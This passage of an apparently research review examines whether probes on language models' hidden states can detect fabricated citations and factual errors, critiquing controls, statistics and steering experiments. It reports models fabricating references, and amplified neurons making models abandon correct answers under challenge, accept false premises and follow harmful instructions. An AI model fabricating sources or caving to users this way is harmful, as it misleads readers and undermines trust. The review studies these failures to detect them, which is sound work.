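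The truth probe was trained on 4,026 statements, half of them true, made from two sets of questions. At the best layer, it distinguished true from false statements it had not seen with an AUROC of 0.947. Naboulsi then applied it to 4,587 citations from the model's own answers, 2,363 of them fabricated, averaging the hidden states over the tokens of each citation. At that layer the AUROC was 0.434, and no other layer exceeded 0.528. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored from 0.398 to 0.625, so 0.434 is consistent with chance and doesn't show that the probe ranks citations backwards.

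A probe of the same type, trained on half of the citations and tested on citations from different questions, reached 0.886. The hidden states therefore do differ between real and fabricated citations, but not along the direction that separates true statements from false ones. One possible reason is that a citation doesn't make a claim that can be true or false, as "The Earth orbits the Sun" does. An author's name and a title only imply that a certain work exists.

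Naboulsi also tested whether the citation probe detects difficult questions rather than fabrication. The study measured difficulty by how often the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, cited anything when given the same question under four prompts. A probe trained to predict this measure scored only 0.522 at separating fabricated from real citations. On questions about obscure or non-existent works, the citation probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe 0.530.

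This control is rather weak. With four prompts, the measure can take only five values, and it reflects whether a model that seldom cites anything happened to do so, which differs from how hard the right source is to recall. A better measure would be how often other models answered the question with a real citation.

Errors in the labels also affect how to read the score of 0.886. In Naboulsi's hand-checked sample, 78% of the citations labelled fabricated really were. If the same is true of the probe's test set, and every citation labelled real is real, a perfect detector of fabrication would win 78% of its comparisons and tie the other 22%, for an AUROC of 0.89. The probe nearly reaches this maximum, and the maximum would be lower if some of the citations labelled real were fabricated. The labels may be cleaner here than in the hand-checked sample, which was chosen to include many fabrications.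 If they aren't, the probe must have learned to predict some of the checker's mistakes.

Naboulsi concludes that the model's hidden states contain information correlated with fabrication, but explicitly declines to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake.

### Reading finished references

Chen and colleagues began by asking whether a model has already committed to an error before it writes the field. Their probes can't answer this because they were applied to references that were already complete. At the third author's name, the hidden state reflects that name, the two before it and the title. A high score therefore shows that the model processes wrong names differently from right ones after they have been written, but not that the error was detectable beforehand.

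The other two studies have the same limitation. Naboulsi averaged over the tokens of the citation itself, and Obeso and colleagues' probe can score a token only after the model has chosen it. Testing for commitment would require reading the hidden state just before the first author's name and predicting whether the names that follow will be correct. Xia and colleagues found signals of this kind for ordinary words in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, so the test seems feasible for references.

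These probes resemble human recognition more than recall. A person who can't remember who wrote a paper may still notice that a suggested name looks wrong. Similarly, a model could fail to produce the right author but still respond differently to a wrong name once it appears in the text.

Obeso and colleagues' experiments across models fit this interpretation. The team trained probes with adapters on five models from four families and ran each probe on text written by the other models. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. When Llama processes an answer that Mistral wrote, its hidden states can't record how Mistral generated a name. The probe must be using either what Llama has retained about that name or something visible in the text, such as the shorter author lists that Naser found in fabricated citations.

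Larger models made better detectors, and every detector did worse on text from larger models. Both results suggest that detection depends partly on the detector's own knowledge, since a small model can't confirm a true detail it hasn't retained. Larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain some of their advantage. Someone who can't see inside a closed model might still check its answers by running them through an open model and reading that model's hidden states, although Obeso and colleagues tested only text from open models.

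### Selecting neurons that predict errors

A probe's weights are spread over the whole hidden state, which makes it hard to say which parts of the model produce the signal. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for individual feed-forward neurons that predict errors in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each neuron they calculated its contribution to the output of its layer,

contribution = |a| × ‖v‖ / ‖y‖,

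where a is the neuron's activation, v is the fixed pattern it adds to the hidden state, and y is the total output of the layer's feed-forward neurons. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a pattern of length 2, in a layer whose output has length 20, contributes 0.05. Averaging over the tokens of a field gives about 1.77 million numbers per reference.

With so many numbers and comparatively few references, some neurons will predict errors by accident. The researchers fitted a classifier with a penalty on its weights w,

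α [0.8 ‖w‖₁ + 0.1 ‖w‖₂²],

where α sets the overall strength. The first term pushes most weights to zero, and the second helps when several neurons carry nearly the same information, because it favours sharing weight among them over picking one arbitrarily. They repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons selected more than 60% of the time. Of these, they used only the ones whose activity went with errors. That left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the test.

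### What changing those neurons does

To test whether the neurons influence errors, Chen and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a constant while the model wrote new references. A constant of 0 silences a neuron, and 4 quadruples its activation. The table shows how often each field was correct when they changed that field's neurons or silenced an equal number of random ones.

| Field | No change | Own neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Own neurons quadrupled |
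|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Silencing raised accuracy by about six points for titles and authors, made almost no difference for DOIs, and lowered accuracy for years and venues. Each condition covers only about 100 references (two citation styles, ten topics and five references per request), so six points is about six references. If the references were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 5.7 points. The gains for titles and authors could easily be due to chance.

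Silencing the author neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, but so did quadrupling the DOI neurons, and silencing the year neurons raised it to 23.2%. Either the neurons are much less specific to their fields than the selection suggests, or changes of this size are mostly noise.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with random neurons (p = 0.062), where four of the five fields did better and venue was practically tied. Their test drops the tie, and with four pairs the lowest p-value it can give is 1/16, or 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the effect. The random control is also odd, because silencing at most a few hundred of 1.77 million neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points. Without that drop, the chosen neurons would look much less beneficial.

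Amplification had the clearest effect, lowering accuracy in all five fields. But amplifying the title neurons fourfold also reduced correct authors to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a specific increase in false titles. The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison. The experiment shows that amplifying these neurons can disrupt references, but it provides little evidence that they normally cause the errors.

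### Related detectors for other kinds of error

Chen and colleagues adapted their approach from *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of short factual answers from six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A classifier using fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons correctly labelled 70% to 84% of trivia answers as right or wrong, compared with 56% to 68% for one using the same number of random neurons.

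In a test that resembles fabricated citation, they asked models about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The classifiers, trained only on trivia, labelled 72% to 97% of the answers correctly in five of the models. In Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 43%, worse than with random neurons.

Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading information from the prompt, abandon correct answers when challenged, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance with whatever the user seems to want. If so, the neurons would affect whether a model supplies a reference, much as Naboulsi's request for two citations did, but would have less effect on which false details the reference contains.

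Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection still worked on Gemma 3 4B, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, though only 0.63 on a set of web search questions. The choice of neurons was less reliable. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected, and changing the penalty on the weights led it to select mostly different ones. Silencing nine of the selected neurons lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas silencing neurons that cause wrong answers should raise it. Chen and colleagues' repeated fits and mixed penalty address unstable selection, but they can't guarantee that the remaining neurons are the only ones with the information.

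Sparse autoencoder features offer another way to keep a detector small. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan et al., 2026) used 100 features from the middle and later layers of Gemma 2 9B, chosen because they raise the score of the wrong answer relative to the right one. A probe on these features reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the kind of data it was trained on. On trivia questions it reached 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the best competing method, which uses ordinary hidden states. One feature was most active when the model confused related people, such as Tesla with Edison. A similar feature might respond when a model credits a paper to another researcher in the same field, but the study did not test citations. The selection method would also need to change for invented papers, because they have no right answer to compare with.

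Without labels, the difference may not stand out. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims wrongly attributed to real outlets, such as *The Lancet*, and then grouped one model's hidden states by similarity. The groups had no obvious relation to whether the response was a hallucination. However, the hallucination labels came from GPT-4.1 without web access, which was about 75% accurate on a standard test.

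### How many warnings would be right

Obeso and colleagues' best probes catch about 70% of false details in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. If π is the share of false references, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

The table applies this to 1,000 references, assuming that the rates for details carry over to whole references.

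| | 20% fabricated | 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated references | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 140 | 14 |
| Missed | 60 | 6 |
| True references wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 12.5% |

The rate in the first column is close to what Topaz and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.8 when it answered, and the rate in the second is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for SSRN. Most warnings are right at the first rate, but seven out of eight are wrong at the second, where an editor who rejected papers because of a warning would mostly be punishing honest authors.

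The detector could still save work in the second case if a person or a database looked up each flagged reference. Checking the 112 flagged references would find 14 of the 20 fabrications, while finding all 20 would require checking all 1,000 references. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4% for half of the flags to be correct, assuming the same detection rate. Raising the threshold that far would also lower the detection rate.

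The assumption about whole references is optimistic, because a detector that flags a reference whenever any one field looks false has several chances to raise a false alarm. With five fields and an independent 10% chance of a false alarm on each, it would flag 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of entirely correct references. The true figure would be lower, since several false alarms would probably fall on the same reference, but a usable detector would need a threshold set on complete references rather than on separate names and dates.

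## Control experiments: do probes read knowledge or surface cues?

Suppose a model writes 200 references and half of them are real. The real ones are mostly famous papers with distinctive titles, such as "Attention Is All You Need", because the model can recall those. The fabricated ones have odd or generic titles assembled from words in the request. A probe could get a high AUROC by separating famous titles from the rest, which a person reading only the references or a program that counts words could also do. That score would not show that the hidden states contain information about the model's own errors.

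Researchers use several controls to test for this:

- They train a second classifier on text alone, either the question or the finished answer. The probe has to beat it.
- They check how well popularity predicts errors, using page views or citation counts.
- They compare the probe with the probabilities the model gives to its own answers. If those already rank right answers above wrong ones, nobody needs to look inside the model.
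- They read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The probe then can't react to how the answer looks, though it can still react to the question.

Most of these experiments concern short factual answers, so their results apply to references only indirectly.

### Predicting refusals and predicting errors

Kazei tested Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions published in November 2026. Many earlier tests combined easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training. On these tests, a probe can predict errors just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. ConfabQA adds questions about obscure older facts, which were probably in the training data but which the model mostly gets wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19% of those about recent events.

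The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The baselines for each probe are four classifiers without access to hidden states. One uses the words of the question, and another uses measurements such as its length. A third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds the question's difficulty group. The table shows by how many percentage points the probe beat the best of these classifiers, including on PopQA and TriviaQA, two established sets of factual questions.

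| What the probe predicts | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer, ConfabQA | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Correct or not, PopQA | 4.4 | not reported | 24.9 |
| Correct or not, TriviaQA | 9.6 | not reported | 21.3 |

On ConfabQA, the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B added little to predictions of correctness. The probe did 2.4 points better than the best text classifier over all questions and 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, so neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. Some advantage would also arise by chance, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers while the text score is the best of four classifiers.

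The probe did much better at predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse or give a wrong answer. It worked best at the final layer, which determines the next token, and this model's refusals nearly always begin with "As". When Kazei converted the probe's direction into tokens, the ten highest-scoring ones were all forms of "as". The probe was therefore largely detecting the word that the model was about to write. The model makes the decision to refuse, so its hidden states must encode that decision, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on facts outside the model.

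Llama 3.2 3B is the exception. On PopQA and TriviaQA, its hidden states predicted correctness far better than the question text did. Refusals counted as incorrect there, and the model refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so the probe might only have been detecting refusals. But when Kazei removed them, margins of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained. Llama's small margin in the first row of the table is weak evidence, because the model gave only 12 wrong answers about recent events and refused the other 475 questions it failed. When a probe fitted on one of the three question sets was tested on the others, Llama's kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label, while Qwen's and Gemma's lost all of theirs.

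Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Kazei suspects the cause is the stage of Llama 3's post-training that taught it to decline questions it had been getting wrong. But the models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would change only that stage.

Mistakes in ConfabQA may also hide some of the signal. An automated check of the 400 questions about the most recent events flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise, and 43 more as ambiguous. A wrong reference answer can cause a correct response to be labeled incorrect but not to be labeled a refusal, so such mistakes would weaken the correctness probe more than the refusal probe.

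### Steering affects mainly the first word

Kazei then took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and steered the model along the refusal direction, changing only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

| Length of the added vector, relative to the hidden state | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers that are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
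| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

With the strongest push along the direction, every answer opened like a refusal, but in most cases the model continued with something like "As of 2024" and answered anyway. In a control, Kazei left the hidden states alone and made the model begin with a refusal opening. About one answer in three again became a refusal. Thirty questions are too few to establish that the two methods are equivalent, but the result suggests that the direction acts mainly by determining the first word.

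Pushing the other way made the model attempt most of the questions it had refused, but nearly all its answers were wrong. So the model had not been refusing questions it could otherwise answer correctly. The push hardly affected questions the model had already answered correctly. Pushing along the direction that best predicted correctness did not make the model more accurate either.

Gemma 2 2B showed a similar but somewhat stronger effect. A push of about 0.3 times the length of its hidden state turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 7% for random directions of the same length. These results suggest caution in interpreting the steering experiments on unfamiliar names, where adding an unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. A direction that reliably produces refusals may affect how the reply begins without encoding what the model can recall.

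### Fabricated security codes

A probe can have a high AUROC and still add almost nothing to information that is available without it. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this on a task that resembles recalling a DOI. They gave models the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and asked for its identifier in ATT&CK or CWE, two public security catalogues, such as T1059 or CWE-79. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a code that isn't in the catalogues. A real code for the wrong technique did not count as an error, so the task measures fabrication, not misattribution.

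The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which fabricated a code in 8% of 8,664 answers.

| Information available to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The codes in the answer | 0.983 |
| Token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and stated confidence | 0.802 |
| Hidden states | 0.944 |
| Everything except hidden states | 0.989 |
| Everything, including hidden states | 0.991 |

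The hidden-state probe looks excellent by itself, but adding it to the other information raised the AUROC by only 0.0016 for the Qwen model and 0.0040 for Llama 3.1 8B. There was little room for improvement on the Qwen model, since even a perfect detector could have raised the AUROC by no more than 0.011.

The codes themselves probably predict errors so well because they recur. The 693 faulty answers contain only 238 different fabricated codes. Li and colleagues kept answers to the same prompt together when they divided the data, but the same code could appear in both the training and the test set. A classifier could therefore memorise that a particular code doesn't exist. The researchers had planned a test on codes absent from the training set, but shared prompts and codes linked 99% of the answers to one another, so they could not divide the data that way.

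The nearest substitute was to split the codes into five blocks and test each detector on a block left out of its training. The detector without hidden states scored only 0.809, compared with 0.832 for hidden states alone and 0.838 for the two together. So hidden states are more useful when memorising codes doesn't help. Fabricated references are probably closer to this case, because an invented title is much less likely to recur than a short code.

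Hidden states also added more on multiple-choice questions about security, with gains of 0.029 for the Qwen model and 0.060 for the Llama model. But Llama usually explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues gave the competing detector the explanation, the gain fell to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and related signals raised the gain for Qwen to 0.257, although it made the combined detector less accurate. A large benefit from hidden states may therefore only mean that the competing detector was weak.

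### When the answer gives the error away

The text of an answer can reveal an error even to someone who doesn't know the subject. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had language models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and apparent completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818. Combining the probe with the visible features was no better than using those features alone. The visible features worked well because the models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

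The labelling method can create a similar problem. When Villuri and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right one, the probe's score rose to 0.856, close to the 0.870 achieved using visible features. A keyword-based label partly measures wording, so a detector sensitive to wording can predict it. Labels for references carry the same risk. If a checker accepts any title similar enough to a real one, a short generic title is more likely to pass by coincidence, and a probe that responds to generic titles would appear to detect whether papers exist.

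Fabricated references can have visible signs too, such as the shorter author lists that Naser found. A comparable test for citations would measure how much a probe improves on a classifier given the number of authors, the title length and whether a DOI is present.

Villuri and colleagues used yes-or-no questions to remove visible cues from the answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of an argument and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the model answered "yes" every time. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

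Much of that information was also in the model's output probabilities. Define the margin as the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", so the model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6.0, 5.2 and 4.9, and three invalid ones have margins of 5.0, 4.1 and 3.8. The model answers "yes" to all six and is right half the time. But the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Raising the threshold from 0 to 4.5 makes five of the six answers correct.

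The real results were very similar. The margin had an AUROC of 0.887, and a better threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four solved examples had nearly the same effect. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the probe was better than the margin by only about 0.01, so almost all the information these models had about the argument was also in their output scores.

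The probe owed some of its success to false conclusions that are implausible in themselves, which it could detect without checking the logic. In Qwen3-0.6B, it still reached 0.817 after the researchers removed the premises. They therefore built another test in which the model had to check the final position of an ant after a series of moves on a grid. The wrong positions were the right answers to other questions, so an answer alone could not reveal that it was wrong. On short routes, the probe reached 0.704 and the margin 0.587, while on long routes both were near chance. Hidden states can therefore contain more information than the output, but on this task their advantage was largest where the model had partly worked out the answer.

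### Before the first word of an answer

A probe that reads the end of the prompt can't use how the answer looks. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used such a probe on three open models as part of a much larger study. They asked models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, eight times each, in both Arabic and English. A fact counted as known if at least three quarters of the answers were correct. For the probe, they compared known facts with facts the model got wrong all eight times.

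| Model | AUROC before the answer | Popularity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.923 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.890 | 0.57 |

Popularity here means how often people view the Wikipedia article. Question length did no better, with an AUROC of at most 0.58. When the researchers compared only questions of similar length, the probe for the largest model still reached 0.831. These results count against the simplest version of the famous-title explanation, but page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appeared in the training data.

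A weakness of the study is that it lists no classifier trained on the words of the question. Some kinds of question are easier than others, and the wording may show which kind it is. For example, a model can guess a person's nationality from their name, but not their exact date of birth. Aijaz and colleagues report that a probe at the first layer scored about 0.5, but it could hardly have done better, because the last token of the prompt belongs to the chat format and is the same for every question. At that layer, attention has not yet brought it any information about the rest of the prompt.

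These results don't necessarily conflict with those for Qwen3-1.7B, where hidden states were little help in predicting correctness, since the two studies measure different things. Aijaz and colleagues left out cases in which a model is right only some of the time, which should be the hardest to classify. They also report the probe's own score, whereas Kazei reports how much the probe adds to a prediction based on the question text. Both studies found a strong signal in a Llama model.

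Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe might succeed by detecting that a fact is obscure in general, without detecting whether this particular model has retained it. Across model families, Aijaz and colleagues divided the number of facts that two models both lacked by the number that at least one lacked. The ratio was between 0.75 and 0.91, while the corresponding ratio for facts the models knew was only 0.16 to 0.61.

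Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, separated these possibilities by using one model's hidden states to predict another model's errors. They gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and read the hidden states before the models answered. If a probe on Gemma predicts Llama's errors as well as a probe on Llama does, the information isn't specific to Llama. On complete sets of factual questions, a probe on another model predicted errors as well as a probe on the model itself for two of the three models.

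However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of those questions. On the rest, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better by about 5%. This advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual question set, but not in mathematics.

This comparison is somewhat biased towards a model's own hidden states. A probe on Gemma may learn that Llama usually succeeds when Gemma does, a rule that fails on every question where they disagree. But to learn this rule, the probe would have to detect whether Gemma will succeed, which is itself information specific to Gemma. The result is therefore good evidence that hidden states contain some information about a model's own recall, though much less than an ordinary AUROC suggests.

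### The dispute over hidden knowledge

A stronger claim is that models contain knowledge they fail to express. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states at the exact tokens of an answer, such as the name in a sentence about who wrote a book. These classifiers detected errors better than existing methods, but a classifier trained on one kind of task often failed on tasks that required a different skill. That fits Naboulsi's finding that a probe trained on true and false statements was useless for citations.

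Zorik Gekhman and others (2025) compared two ways of scoring candidate answers to factual questions, one using hidden states and the other using the answers' token probabilities. Villuri and colleagues report that the study found a relative gap of 40% in favour of hidden states. For example, if token probabilities scored 0.50, hidden states would score 0.70.

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar gap for economic statistics. With only a few dozen labelled examples, a linear model trained on hidden states often estimated a figure more accurately than the language model's own answer, especially for less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The language model may not have stored each figure, though. Its hidden states could contain related facts, such as how rich or urban a region is, and the linear model could learn from the labelled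 examples how those facts relate to the statistic.

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output. This seems to contradict Gekhman and others, who also compared hidden states with output probabilities, but the different tasks may explain the different results. Judging a supplied conclusion takes a single "yes" or "no", whereas answering a factual question may take several tokens, and an unlikely first token lowers the probability of the whole answer even if the model would classify it as correct. Testing both methods on the same questions would show whether the findings conflict.

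Orgad and colleagues show that hidden states contain information about errors. This claim is easier to reconcile with the negative results, because it can be true even if the output contains much of the same information. Li and colleagues note that the classifiers Orgad's team trained had a limited advantage over the output scores when tested on new kinds of data.

Writing a reference requires producing names and titles, so the experiments on factual recall are the better guide. Even there, "hidden knowledge" can mean that a model's hidden states indicate an answer is wrong or that they contain the right answer, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, the hidden states might indicate that "Karpathy" is the wrong author without containing the right one. A warning system could then use them to flag the reference, but the model could not correct it.

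### Errors built on real associations

Probes may also miss some kinds of error. In a 2025 study summarised by Ashuach and colleagues, Chi Seng Cheang and others argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is retrieving stored information. When a model retrieves the wrong information, its hidden states look like those for a correct answer.

Suppose someone asks for the author of a paper on neural networks, and the model names a famous researcher in that field who didn't write it. The name comes from a real association in the weights, so the computation may closely resemble correct recall. If the model has instead retained nothing relevant and makes up a name from common surnames, the computation should look different. People make errors similar to the first kind, and are often as confident about a word they falsely remember as about one they studied.

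This can be true even if a probe does well on average. When every kind of error faces the same set of true references, the overall AUROC is

A = q·A₁ + (1 − q)·A₂,

where q is the share of errors without a real association, A₁ is the AUROC for those errors, and A₂ is the AUROC for the rest. Suppose 80% of the false references are pure inventions that the probe detects with an AUROC of 0.95. The other 20% are built on real associations, and the probe is only guessing at 0.5. The overall figure is 0.86, which is close to those for the citation probes. The probe would still be useless for a fifth of the errors.

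So the findings of Cheang and others don't necessarily conflict with those of Orgad and colleagues, whose classifiers are applied to a mixture of errors, but they do conflict with the idea that hidden states contain a general signal of falsehood. If Cheang's findings hold for references, probes should catch fabricated citations more easily than misattributed ones. A researcher could test this by dividing false author names by whether they are strongly linked to the paper's topic, then calculating an AUROC for each group.

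The Karpathy citation in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the harder cases, since the author and the title both belong to deep learning and the known-entity features were active. Reading the model's state before it answers might not help here, because the model does have information about Karpathy, and a probe that detects successful retrieval could respond to that information.

### Asking the model about its own reference

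Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues looked for inconsistency in what a model writes about its own references. Their direct questions asked whether a reference exists. For the indirect questions, they gave the model the title in a fresh conversation and asked several times who wrote the work. They reasoned that a model that can cite a real work should be able to name its authors again, while a model that made up the title has to make up the authors each time. They found that models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references but often recalled who wrote the real ones.

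Asking a model who wrote a paper it cited requires no access to hidden states, so the method works on closed models. It checks whether the title leads back to the same authors, which is more specific than measuring the model's general confidence. This could help catch errors built on real associations, because the model can still link a title to the right author after making a mistake going from author to title. For example, a model that credits Karpathy with the ImageNet paper might name Krizhevsky when asked who wrote it, which would expose the error.

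Consistency can mislead in both directions. A model may repeat the same wrong name every time, as Qwen2.5-72B did with "isolationism". A real paper can also fail the test if the model has retained its title but not its co-authors, which would happen often because models frequently get co-authors wrong. Comparing only the first author would avoid many of these false alarms.

Another problem with asking a model directly whether a reference exists is that it may answer "yes" every time. The experiments on logical conclusions suggest a remedy. The margin between "yes" and "no" in the output probabilities may still be larger for real references than for invented ones, so someone with access to those probabilities could rank references by that margin instead of relying on the model's written answer.

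In the task with security codes, a detector that used token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers did worse than one that used the hidden states. But the first detector measured agreement by repeating the original question, whereas Agrawal and colleagues asked a new question about the answer. To find out whether a citation probe adds anything, a researcher could compare it with their indirect questions and with a classifier that uses only the text. All three would be tested on the same references, covering works and topics that were not in the training data.
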